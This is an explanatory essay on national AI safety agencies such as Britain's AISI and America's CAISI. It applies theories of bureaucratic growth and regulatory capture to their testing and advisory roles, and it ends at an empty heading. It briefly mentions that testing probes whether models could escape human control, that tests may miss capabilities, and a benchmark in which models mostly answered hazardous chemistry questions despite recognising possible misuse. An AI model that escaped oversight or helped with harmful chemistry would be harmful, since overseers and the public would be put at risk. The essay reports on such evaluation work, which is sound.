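# Mandate expansion and capture in national AI safety agencies

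## What AI safety agencies do, and what mandate expansion and capture mean

An AI safety agency is a national public body whose main task is to assess or reduce risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten countries besides Britain. These agencies focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which are made by a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the agencies test models, do research and advise their governments, but few can give a company an order.

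Governments are now considering laws on frontier models, and an agency that understands the technology is an obvious source of advice on drafts. This role may lead to mandate expansion, in which the agency takes on more and more subjects, including some that no test can settle. It may also lead to capture, in which companies or politicians come to steer what the agency finds and recommends. A mandate, or remit, is the set of tasks and powers that a statute, an executive order or a ministerial decision gives to an agency. People use both "mandate expansion" and "capture" as accusations about as often as descriptions, so it matters how each is defined.

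### Where the agencies sit and what they test

Britain's agency is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026 the Prime Minister moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The same department now promotes AI and houses the people who test it, because responsibility for AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector moved there at the same time, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

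The American agency, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 its official name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

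*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped these two with Japan's institute as a "first wave". All three sit inside government, rely on technical staff and concentrate on the safety of advanced systems. None has regulatory powers, and none is responsible for all of its government's work on AI. Their core activity is testing, and their research, standards work and cooperation with other governments and industry grow out of it. The Japanese institute differs in that it announced it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on tests from abroad. Araujo and colleagues saw the institutes' small size as an advantage, because an office that does not hand out money or make rules can avoid much of the procedure that such work requires.

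Testing before release starts when a company agrees to let the agency use a model that the public cannot yet use. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, describes three methods. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to the model and give a quick measure of its abilities. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat probe the model at length through realistic scenarios. In human uplift studies, which resemble clinical trials, novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task with the help of AI, and researchers measure how much the help improves their results. AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year. Its founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out what it looks for: help with cyber-attacks and weapons, harm to society, weak safeguards, and abilities that could let a system escape human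 control.

Such tests are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. Completing an attack shows that a model is capable of it, but a model may fail only because the testers did not draw out everything it could do. DSIT identified this gap as a research problem from the start. It also said that AISI would not declare any system "safe" and would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

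AISI and CAISI are technical institutes that test, research and advise, but cannot compel companies to act. A regulator can make or enforce binding rules. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does both kinds of work. As the Associated Press describes it, the agency runs cars into walls, analyses and shares the data, and then prescribes national standards. AISI and CAISI do the equivalent of the crash testing, and they depend on developers for access to models before release. The European Union's AI Office is closer to the car regulator, because it both evaluates models and enforces the EU's AI Act.

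Without this power, a technical institute has to rely on companies' voluntary cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that such cooperation does not guarantee that AISI sees a model before release, that it learns of incidents, or that anyone acts when its assessment differs from the company's.

### Three ways into lawmaking

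An agency without powers can still affect a law. The loosest way is to give informal advice when a minister or legislator asks for it, though no rule obliges anyone to ask or to listen. For example, on 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks of AI, and his office published the letter the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters story, quotes the institute's view that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee when he argued for an agreement among the G20 countries. He had asked the institute to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but nothing in this kind of arrangement would have obliged him to share it with Parliament.

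CAISI exerts its influence through the executive branch. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by the news site The Information, CAISI has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the voluntary framework, which it had completed in August. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how much weight the framework gives CAISI's results.

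A duty to consult is firmer, because it legally requires a government or legislature to ask a named body for its opinion before adopting certain laws. European data protection authorities are the familiar example of such a body. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have this right to be consulted. In 2023 DSIT said that AISI's research would "inform" policymaking but that the institute would not determine regulation. A year later the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, but Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI when the MPs reported in November 2026.

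The third way is to write the standards that a law refers to. Araujo and colleagues separate two stages that people often confuse. Developing a standard means finding good practice and turning it into common guidelines, while setting one means turning guidelines into rules that organisations can act on and that authorities can often enforce. CAISI works mainly at the first stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for public comment on a draft guide from the center ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the official American term for AI under an executive order). Its guidance on incidents during AI training and testing, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises, is also voluntary. Such guidance gains legal force only if a statute or contract refers to it. After that, whoever revises the guidance can change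 what the law requires without a vote.

The EU has gone further. Companies that follow the codes of practice under the AI Act can rely on them to show compliance, while other companies must prove it by more burdensome means. In Britain, Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that AISI helped to develop standards but left a separate hub under the Alan Turing Institute to set them. That may be changing, since Burnham's office has promised that AISI will publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss.

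In cybersecurity, the American government has given the stronger role to another body, the National Security Agency. Executive Order 14409, of 2026, sets up a classified assessment of what AI models can do in cyber-attack and defence. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the agency's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. Although developers participate voluntarily, a finding that a model crosses the threshold now triggers a government request for access to it for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The federation objects that nobody outside checks either the threshold or the finding.

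### What counts as mandate expansion

Mandate expansion is a lasting addition to the subjects an agency covers or the powers it holds, whether by formal decision or through practice. Cases differ so much that it helps to ask three questions about each.

1. Who started it: the agency, ministers or the legislature?
2. By what route did it come: a statute, a budget with money for a new subject, or a change in everyday practice?
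3. Into what did the agency expand: technical matters or political ones?

The first answer distinguishes an ambitious agency from one given an awkward job it never wanted. The second affects how easily people will notice the expansion, because a statute needs a public vote, while a change of practice may leave little record. The third rests on the difference between technical and political matters. Tests and measurement can largely settle technical questions, such as whether a safeguard holds. Political questions, such as those about acceptable risk, speech, jobs or the pace of development, depend on whose interests or values prevail.

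An invented case shows how close technical and political questions can be. A bill would require a licence for any model that gives novices "substantial help" in making a toxic chemical, and legislators ask a technical institute whether anyone can measure that. The institute proposes an uplift study on a harmless stand-in task. If 10 per cent of novices succeed with ordinary internet access, and the bill sets the threshold at 25 per cent with the model, the study needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The institute can therefore say with some confidence that the threshold is measurable. Then a minister asks whether 25 per cent is acceptable. A study can't determine that, because the answer depends on what the model is worth to chemists, students and its maker, on who would suffer from an attack,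 and on how much danger some people should bear for the benefit of others.

The slide can also happen without a second question. If the bill had set its threshold at 15 per cent, the same study would need nearly 700 people in each group, and the testers might well recommend 25 per cent because they have the resources to measure it. Their advice would look entirely technical, but it would exempt more dangerous models from the licence.

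Answering one minister's question does not yet expand the institute's mandate, since nothing lasting has changed. If ministers keep asking and the institute hires economists and ethicists to reply, its mandate has grown. In that case, ministers started the expansion, it happened through practice, and it extended the mandate to political questions. If the institute had volunteered its view of the 25 per cent, it would have started the expansion itself. If it had sent the question back to the minister, its mandate would not have changed.

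British MPs want different people to answer the two questions. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises their plan, under which ministers decide what risks society should accept, AISI supplies technical evidence, and a separate regulator enforces the result. The example of the 15 per cent threshold suggests that these roles will overlap somewhat in practice, because those who supply the evidence also influence which limits look practicable.

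Whether an agency's mandate has expanded depends on its original scope, and AISI's was wide. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. DSIT listed biased outputs, persuasion and effects on democracy among AISI's early subjects and expected the list to grow. A later study of chatbots and elections would therefore add little or nothing to AISI's 2023 mandate, but a legal power to demand access to models would expand it greatly, even if AISI kept testing for the same dangers.

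Other changes can be mistaken for expansion. In mandate redirection, an agency drops some subjects and adds others with no clear net growth, as when it stops working on bias and starts working on fraud. In contraction, it loses subjects or powers and gains nothing comparable. An agency's size is a poor guide to whether its mandate has changed. Doubling the staff who run the same tests leaves the mandate unchanged. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office did not by itself add a subject or a power, though it may affect the institute's influence.

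### Industry capture and political capture

Industry capture occurs when the companies an agency oversees or tests steer it away from the public interest and towards their own interests. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for anyone who alleges it. The critic must show what the public interest was, that the agency departed from it, and that the industry's actions led to the departure.

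The first two parts are easier to show for a technical institute than for most agencies, as long as the institute keeps to technical matters. The public has an interest in an accurate report of whether a safeguard works, and a second laboratory with the same access can repeat the test. If the institute starts giving opinions on acceptable risk, a laboratory can't check them this way. A lenient opinion might be a sign of capture or an honest view that the benefits justify the danger. Expansion into political matters can therefore make capture harder to prove, whether or not it makes capture more likely.

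Because capture requires action by the industry, many cases that look suspicious do not qualify. An institute may publish little because it has little money, and it may side with a company because the company is right. But voluntary access does give developers a way to influence an agency, since a developer that dislikes a report can withhold its next model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe AISI as dependent on the goodwill of the companies whose systems it tests. Even an agency without legal powers can be worth influencing, because companies have reason to care which dangers it tests for, when it publishes and how it words its guidance.

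Political capture occurs when office-holders steer an agency's findings or decisions for ends outside its mandate. Ministers steer agencies all the time, and in a democracy they should, so steering within the mandate is not capture. For example, a minister who tells an institute to put cyber-attacks first is setting priorities, while one who strikes out an unwelcome result about a favoured company is engaging in political capture.

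In the autumn of 2026, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the technology industry; others think that a closer tie could bring it prominence and perhaps money. The new reporting line gives office-holders an opportunity to influence CAISI, but showing political capture would require evidence of an altered finding, or of some other decision made to serve an end outside CAISI's mandate. It would also be industry capture only if companies had worked to bring it about.

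Cooperation with companies is neither mandate expansion nor capture. A technical institute that kept its distance from developers would have no unreleased models to test, and much of the expertise it needs is in industry. Araujo and colleagues report that critics see the relationship as productively close but still worry about impartiality, which seems fair. A recent joint project helps show where cooperation would become capture. Scale AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI models, developed a chemistry benchmark of 600 questions in partnership with CAISI and ran about 30 frontier models on it. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company reports that models mostly answered questions even when they had recognised a possible harmful use, an unflattering result for the developers. A company did much of the work, and the public got a new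 measure of a real danger. If a developer had persuaded CAISI to drop the questions on which its own model did badly, the same partnership would have met all three of Carpenter and Moss's conditions for capture.

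## Why theory expects an agency's remit to grow, and when it does not

Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1960s about what the heads of public agencies want. If agency heads mainly want bigger budgets, an agency advising on a bill will probably recommend more work for itself. It may recommend less work if they mainly want to be left alone to do a job they are good at. But officials rarely decide their own remit, so a theory of mandate expansion also has to explain why legislators would agree to expand it.

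### The budget-maximising bureau

The best-known argument for expecting agencies to grow comes from the economist William Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*. He assumed that the head of a bureau seeks the largest possible budget, and that the bureau offers the legislature a package of work for a total budget rather than pricing each unit. He argued that salary, reputation, power and even the ease of running the bureau all rise with the budget, so even an official who only wanted to do good would seek more money.

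In an invented example, a technical institute carries out Q model evaluations a year at £60,000 each, and the legislature would pay at most 100Q − Q² thousand pounds for them. Each further evaluation is worth less than the one before. The 20th is worth £61,000 to the legislature and the 21st only £59,000, so the efficient number is 20. The 20 evaluations cost £1.2 million and are worth £1.6 million, a gain of £400,000.

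The head of the institute wants the largest budget that still covers the costs. Setting 100Q − Q² equal to 60Q gives 40 evaluations and a budget of £2.4 million. The last 20 evaluations cost £1.2 million but are worth only £800,000, and this £400,000 loss cancels the entire net gain from the first 20.

The legislature agrees to this because it doesn't know what a smaller programme would cost. Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that the bureau finds the largest output whose cost is just below its value to the legislature, then exaggerates the cost of anything less. Here the institute would have to claim that 20 evaluations cost at least £1.6 million. Miller and Moe call this advantage an effective monopoly over information about the true costs. A legislature that can get a quote from a second laboratory is much harder to fool. Niskanen expected competing bureaus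 to be relatively efficient, and he complained that reformers kept merging them.

His model also applies to growth over time. If a frightening incident raises the value of every evaluation by £10,000, the efficient number rises from 20 to 25, while the institute's rises from 40 to 50, twice the increase. Officials therefore gain a lot by persuading others that their work is needed, and Niskanen expected them to spend a significant part of their time doing so.

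The argument so far covers only the volume of work, so explaining mandate expansion takes a further step. Because each extra evaluation on a familiar subject is worth less, an official who wants a bigger budget will eventually look for a new subject, where the first evaluation is still worth a great deal. Falling costs could help fund the first work on that subject. If an evaluation cost only £40,000, the institute would stop at 50, since the legislature would pay nothing for a 51st. Its budget would be £2.5 million and its true costs £2 million, leaving £500,000 that it could spend on the new subject.

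### Officials who turn work down

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought Niskanen was wrong about what motivates agencies. As Ellison (1995) explains in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy*, Wilson argued that agencies above all want autonomy, which means undisputed control of their own area, with few rivals and few political constraints. Larger budgets and new powers may threaten that autonomy, because each new responsibility brings more legislators and interest groups who expect a say.

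*A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (Ting, 2002) recounts several of Wilson's examples. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) resisted narcotics work, the Navy neglected sealift and the Air Force neglected airlift, although these tasks were close to what the organisations already did and could have brought in money. The policy consultant who blogs as davekasten adds two more cases from Wilson's book *Bureaucracy*. The Department of Agriculture tried to give away the food stamp programme, which made up two thirds of its budget. At the Social Security Administration, staff who had been proud of getting pensions out on time suddenly had to judge who was disabled enough for a new benefit. Morale collapsed, the agency missed deadlines, and it quarrelled constantly with Congress.

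The last case seems closest to the position of a technical institute. Testers who know how to measure what a model can do would have to start deciding how much danger is acceptable, which is a different and more contentious job. The cases also show a weakness in Niskanen's argument. He counted ease of management among the things that rise with the budget, but it plainly fell for the Social Security Administration.

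In *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), Wilson's former student John DiIulio says Wilson more broadly doubted that any single goal explained officials' choices, which also reflected their workload, their own convictions and the expectations of colleagues inside and outside the agency.

But the desire for autonomy can also lead an agency to expand. It may take on a neighbouring subject to keep a rival from disputing its control, or adopt a new goal to survive a change in politics. Ellison gives the example of the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds and maintains American waterworks. After a major environmental law in 1969, the Corps adopted environmental goals, reorganised itself and let citizens take part in decisions, but its central task of developing water resources did not change. Ellison attributes this to the Corps protecting its autonomy.

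This flexibility makes Wilson's theory hard to test, since both accepting and refusing a task can count as a defence of autonomy. Caughey et al. (2009) also point out that scholars use "autonomy" in several senses. Ting asks why a legislature that knows a new task will cost more would not simply pay for it. He suggests that the agency's real fear may be losing slack, meaning money that it can spend as it likes.

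In Ting's own model, the legislature chooses whether to give tasks to one agency or to several. Legislators cannot observe how an agency divides its effort, only whether each task succeeds. When they want more done on every task than the agency does, they may do best to give one agency all the tasks and reward it most when all of them succeed. When the agency is keener than they are, splitting the tasks between agencies with separate budgets stops it from moving money to its favourite task. On this reasoning, legislators who think a testing institute worries too much about AI should give new subjects to another agency.

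Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, offered another reply to Niskanen. In his "bureau-shaping" theory, senior officials care more about the kind of work they do than about the size of their budget. They want to advise ministers, and they will hand routine administration to a separate body even if their department shrinks. The theory suggests that the leaders of a technical institute might likewise hand routine tests to contractors and spend their own time on policy. The institute could then move into political matters without gaining staff or money, and anyone who watched only its budget would miss the change.

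*Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall* (Marsh, Smith and Richards, 2000) tests Dunleavy's theory against the creation of Britain's Next Steps agencies, which took over much of the government's administrative work from 1988. It draws on interviews with 77 senior civil servants, 51 of them retired, from four departments. Some liked management, and many did not separate it from policy. Politicians had played the main part in starting the reforms, which left senior officials with more management to do. Retired officials may remember their motives as better than they were, and four departments may not represent the whole government. Even so, the study gives a reason to check who asked for a change of remit before explaining it by what officials wanted.

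Daniel Carpenter, who also co-wrote the standard for proving capture, offers the reply that probably best fits a testing institute. *Reputation and Power*, his history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), argues that the agency's power over the medicines industry comes from its reputation for competence and vigilance, and that this reputation also limits what it can do. Carpenter told the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive that the "power hungry" FDA is a myth. He said its officials usually want authority when they think they can use it for public health, and that they argue at length about which actions would be credible.

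*Organizational reputation and jurisdictional claims* (Maor, 2010) uses reputation to explain when a regulator claims authority over a new technology. A claim is most likely when the regulator's reputation is at stake, for example because new information shows that the technology could do serious harm. A rival can also prompt a claim by trying to formalise its own authority, or by failing to do so when officially required to. The evidence comes from a history of the FDA, so it illustrates the theory better than it tests it.

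The general mechanism has some statistical support. In *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement*, Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2013) studied how long two FDA divisions took to send warning letters. Nearly all public criticism accused the divisions of enforcing too little, and they acted more slowly when coverage of the FDA's consumer protection work was more favourable. The study concerns the pace of work within an existing mandate, but it suggests that the kind of criticism an agency fears affects what it does. An AI safety agency that mainly fears missing a danger has reason to take on more subjects, while one that mainly fears looking partisan or unscientific will be wary of any question its tests can't answer.

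### Why legislators delegate

Legislators and ministers have to grant most new powers, whatever officials want. A common explanation of why they do so is that legislators must write a law before they know the conditions in which it will apply, while an agency can decide after it learns them. Ting gives as an example a 1999 model by David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran. A much simpler version can show the reasoning.

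Suppose the outcome of a law is the policy plus a shock that is equally likely to take any value from −R to R. The legislature wants an outcome of 0 and the agency wants d. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual outcome and the one it wants, so a miss twice as large is four times as bad.

If the legislature keeps control, it writes a policy of 0 into the statute and accepts whatever shock arrives. Its average loss is then the average squared shock, R²/3. If it delegates, the agency sees the shock and offsets it so that the outcome is always d, and the legislature's loss is d². The legislature therefore does better by delegating when d² is less than R²/3, which means when d is below R/√3, or about 0.58R.

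When R = 1, the legislature's loss from keeping control is 0.33. Delegating to an agency with d = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25, so the legislature should delegate. At d = 0.7 the loss from delegating is 0.49, so it should write the rule itself. If R doubles to 2, the loss from keeping control rises to 1.33, and delegating is better even when d = 1.1.

R stands for everything that legislators cannot foresee between passing a law and amending it. If they amend it every four years, a technology that changes twice as fast can drift roughly twice as far from what they expected, which doubles R and quadruples the cost of control. Fast progress favours delegation only when it is also hard to predict. If everyone knew that models would improve by the same amount each year, the statute could include a threshold that rose on schedule, and R would stay small.

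The agency must also be able to see what is happening. Suppose its estimate of the shock can be wrong by up to r in either direction. The loss from delegation is then d² + r²/3. With R = 1 and r = 0.8, the legislature should accept a d of at most about 0.35, down from 0.58. Current tests of frontier models are better at finding a danger than at ruling it out, so r is unlikely to be small. Delegation stops making sense if the technology moves too fast for the agency as well as the legislature.

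In the model, legislators delegate because the agency knows more about the facts, but the outcome is d, the agency's own preference. They therefore hand over a political choice along with a technical one. They can reduce the problem by delegating within limits, for instance by letting an agency move a threshold only inside a band that the statute sets.

### What an adviser can credibly tell a legislature

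Under a duty to consult, the legislature keeps the decision and asks the agency only for what it knows. This looks safer, but a model of strategic advice published in 1982 by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel shows how much information can be lost between the two sides, even when they nearly agree.

Let the true severity of a danger be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the adviser knows it. The legislature wants a law whose strictness equals the severity, and the adviser wants one stricter by 1/20. Each again loses the square of the gap between the law's actual strictness and the strictness it wants. Giving advice takes no effort or money, and nobody can check the advice.

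The adviser cannot credibly report an exact number. If legislators believed every report, an adviser who saw 0.50 would say 0.55, and legislators who knew this would stop taking reports at face value. Vague reports are more credible. An adviser who can choose only between broad categories can exaggerate only by a large amount, which would often produce a stricter law than it wants. With a bias of 1/20, it can credibly distinguish at most three intervals.

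| True severity | Strictness of the law that follows |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The legislature responds to each report by setting the law at the midpoint of the reported interval. The boundary between two intervals falls at the severity where the adviser is indifferent between the two reports. At a severity of 0.13, for example, the adviser would like a law of 0.18, which is halfway between the laws of 0.07 and 0.30 that the two reports would produce. The intervals get wider towards the top because the adviser prefers stricter laws than the legislature does. As a result, legislators can tell a negligible danger from a moderate one, but they can't tell a severity of 0.5 from one of 0.95.

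The agency's bias may well grow when the bill would give it new powers. Suppose that a stricter law means a larger role for the agency, and that this raises its bias from 1/20 to 1/5. Only two intervals then remain, with the cut at 0.1, so the agency can credibly say only whether a danger is in the lowest tenth of the scale. At a bias of 1/4 or above, it cannot credibly say anything about the danger.

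In Crawford and Sobel's model, the legislature makes the decision and isn't fooled, because it knows the adviser's bias and allows for it. But it discounts true warnings along with exaggerated ones. Legislators therefore learn least from an expert agency when the agency's own future depends on the answer, even if the agency is right. Daniel Epstein raises a stronger concern in *Fundamental Tensions in Building a Department of Government Disruption, Part II*, arguing that bureaucratic power is most arbitrary when agencies determine the scope of their own jurisdiction.

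If Wilson is right, the bias might even point the other way, because an agency that dreads becoming a regulator would prefer a weaker law than the legislature does. With a bias of 1/20 in that direction, the cuts would move to 0.53 and 0.87. The agency's reassurances would be vague and its alarms more precise, so a technical institute that asks for powers it is known not to want deserves particular attention.

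Consultation can also lead to delegation. With no advice, the legislature's average loss in this example is 0.083. Advice from an adviser with a bias of 1/20 cuts the loss to 0.016, but letting that adviser decide would cut it to 0.0025. With a bias of 1/5, the loss is 0.061 with advice and 0.04 with delegation. Legislators who find an agency's opinions too vague to use may therefore conclude that the agency should decide. Neither calculation includes the loss of democratic control or the difficulty of taking a power back, which many legislators would weigh heavily.

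A legislature could get more informative advice by deciding who gets a new power separately from how strict the rule should be, which would remove part of the adviser's stake in the answer. It could also ask for claims that others can check, since the model's bleak results depend on the advice being unverifiable.

### What is different about AI

These theories are mostly about agencies in general. Three features of AI affect what they predict.

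**One model serves many sectors.** The same AI model can draft letters for a hospital, answer a bank's customers and help a student with chemistry, so an evaluation of its safeguards is useful to several departments. In Niskanen's theory, this extra demand has the same effect as the frightening incident. Ting assumed that an agency saves nothing by combining tasks, but here the savings could be large because several departments can use the same test results. Both considerations predict that the agency's remit will expand to technical matters in more and more sectors. Wilson's theory suggests that this growth would slow in sectors such as medicines and banking, where existing regulators will defend their jurisdiction. Maor's theory allows for a race instead, in which one regulator's claim to jurisdiction provokes another's.

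The pressure to take on political matters is less direct. A safeguard that blocks dangerous chemistry also blocks some legitimate chemists, and a sector regulator has no authority to weigh one industry's loss against another's safety. Ministers could make that decision themselves, and the agency's mandate would grow into political matters only if they left it to the agency. The prediction of technical growth would be weakened if sector regulators built their own testing teams and the AI agency's list of subjects stayed the same while models spread through the economy.

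**Capabilities change faster than statutes.** This raises R, so the theory predicts that legislators will give agencies more power to set and revise rules after a law has passed. Some of this growth would be technical, because new capabilities need new tests. The more important part would be political, because each update to a licensing threshold is a new decision about how much risk the public bears.

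The best evidence against this explanation would come from comparing subjects within the same law. The explanation would be wrong if legislators gave an agency no more discretion over fast-changing subjects than over slow ones, or if they themselves revised the thresholds as often as the technology required. The absence of any law would be harder to interpret, because the model covers only keeping control and delegating, and legislators can also do neither. Ministers might then turn to the agency informally, and its mandate would grow through practice, without a vote.

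**Few people outside the companies can test frontier models.** An agency with access to unreleased models and the staff to examine them has something close to the monopoly on information in Niskanen's model. Other public bodies have few other places to take questions about frontier models, so the theory predicts that the agency's remit will grow into technical matters. The shortage of testers also removes the check that makes technical advice credible, because others have to take a result on trust if no second laboratory can repeat it. An agency could therefore expand into political decisions unnoticed, by letting its own view of acceptable risk affect a threshold.

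If universities and independent auditors gained similar access and the agency's list of subjects kept growing just as fast, scarce expertise could not be the main cause of that growth. The American government chose the National Security Agency over CAISI for the cyber assessments, which suggests that scarce expertise may attract new work to the public sector without bringing it to the AI safety agency.

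## How theory explains capture

Theories of agency growth deal mainly with officials and legislators. Theories of capture add the regulated companies, which have money and a direct interest in the outcome, and usually know the product better than anyone in government. The early theories explain how a few companies can have more influence than millions of voters. Later ones examine why officials in the agency might keep quiet about something they have found.

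### A few large winners and many small losers

In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He thought criticising the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railways was as pointless as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries.

His explanation starts with voters who have good reason to be ignorant. He estimated that American oil import quotas cost at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 for each of the roughly 200 million Americans at the time. Few people would study oil policy to save $25, but the quotas were worth about $2.5 billion to the refiners by his account, which gave them a strong reason to study it. A politician who refuses such an industry makes a determined enemy and gains few votes in return.

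Refiners preferred quotas to cash because they would have had to share a subsidy with every newcomer. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. His best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. On this view, an established AI developer would rather have a licensing requirement that newcomers can't afford than a grant.

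Rules that protect the public can also have this effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) cites American drug approval and the banking reforms of 2010, whose costs large companies bear more easily than small ones. But Stigler also found that small firms can gain from politics when an industry has many of them. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import oil equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Frontier AI has too few developers for the small ones to have much political influence of this kind.

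Stigler's own evidence is weaker than his article's fame suggests. He examined the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Limits were higher where farmers owned more lorries, where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from road transport, and where roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel lorries and a quarter for six-wheel ones. The farm and railway results fit his theory, but a highway department acting in the public interest would also allow heavier lorries on better roads. He then tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, and more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. According to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George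 J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) turned Stigler's argument into a formal model with a milder conclusion. Favours to an industry have diminishing returns for a politician because they provoke opposition that takes resources to quiet. In a much simplified version, suppose a favour worth t million pounds to a company brings a minister 12t units of political support but provokes opposition that takes away t² units. The minister does best by granting a favour worth £6 million, even if the company asked for £20 million. If a scandal doubles the opposition, the best favour falls to £3 million. Capture is therefore a matter of degree and depends on how much voters notice.

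Voters can see the price of petrol for themselves, but almost nobody outside the developer and the agency can tell whether the safeguards on an unreleased AI model work. The public therefore depends heavily on what the agency chooses to report.

### What it takes to make an agency speak

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models an agency that can stay silent about what it knows. The agency oversees a monopoly whose costs may be high or low. The company knows which, the agency sometimes finds out, and Congress sees only the agency's report. If Congress knows that costs are low, it pays the company no more than necessary. Otherwise, a low-cost company can pass for a high-cost one and keep the difference.

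The agency can show Congress its evidence or claim to have found nothing, but it can't forge evidence. The company therefore gains from the agency's silence only when the agency has discovered that costs are low.

A technical institute that discovers a weak safeguard is in much the same position. It can publish the result or report that its tests found no problem. Since a test can easily miss a danger, a concealed result would look just like an honest failure to find one.

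Suppose the institute's silence is worth £10 million to the developer, which will spend up to that amount on favours for officials. A favour is usually worth less to officials than it costs the company, because it may be illegal, they would prefer cash, or it offends their sense of public service. If officials value each pound spent on them at 40p, the favours are worth at most £4 million to them. To outweigh these favours, the legislature must make disclosure worth at least £4 million more to officials than silence.

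In their working paper, Laffont and Tirole (1988) write the cost of giving officials a favour worth £1 as 1 + λ. The reward for disclosure must then be at least the company's stake divided by 1 + λ. If officials get 40p of value from each pound spent, λ is 1.5, and a £10 million stake requires a reward of at least £4 million.

The reward could be promotion, a larger research budget or professional credit for the discovery, as long as officials value it enough. If it is money, the government pays only when the agency produces evidence. Taxes also distort the economy, and Laffont and Tirole put this cost at about 30 cents for each dollar raised in the United States. At that rate, a reward of £4 million would cost society £1.2 million, because the £4 million itself is a transfer to officials.

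A legislature can reduce the reward it needs to offer. A ban on later jobs in the industry might cut the value of each pound of favours from 40p to 20p, which would halve the necessary reward to £2 million. A second laboratory with an even chance of finding and publishing the same flaw would halve the expected value of silence, which would also halve the reward. With both measures, £1 million would be enough.

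Laffont and Tirole emphasize reducing the company's stake in capture. In their model, Congress moves the company's contract closer to simple reimbursement of costs, so that a low-cost company has less to hide. This gives the company less reason to be efficient and leaves it with less profit than it would make if capture were impossible. Officials end up taking no bribes, but the precautions still leave society worse off than if capture were impossible. An AI law could apply the same idea by not making everything depend on one test. If a single failure bans a model outright, an official's silence about it is extremely valuable to the company. Requiring further safeguards instead would make that silence less valuable, although it may also deter less.

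Bribes are the least common of the favours that Laffont and Tirole describe. Companies can also offer agency staff future jobs, build personal relationships with them, refrain from criticising the agency in public, or help elected officials with influence over it.

The prospect of a job with a developer can influence a government tester even if nobody makes her an offer. Suppose a developer would pay her £200,000 a year more than the government for five years, and she thinks a damaging report would lower her chance of being hired by 10 percentage points. Publishing the report would cost her £100,000 in expected pay. She may be wrong, since a developer might want to hire whoever found the flaw. In that case, the prospect of a job would encourage thorough testing.

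The model's largest omission is political capture. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants to serve the public, which they admit is an oversimplification. Legislators who benefit when an agency withholds information have no reason to reward it for disclosing that information.

### Capture without a favour

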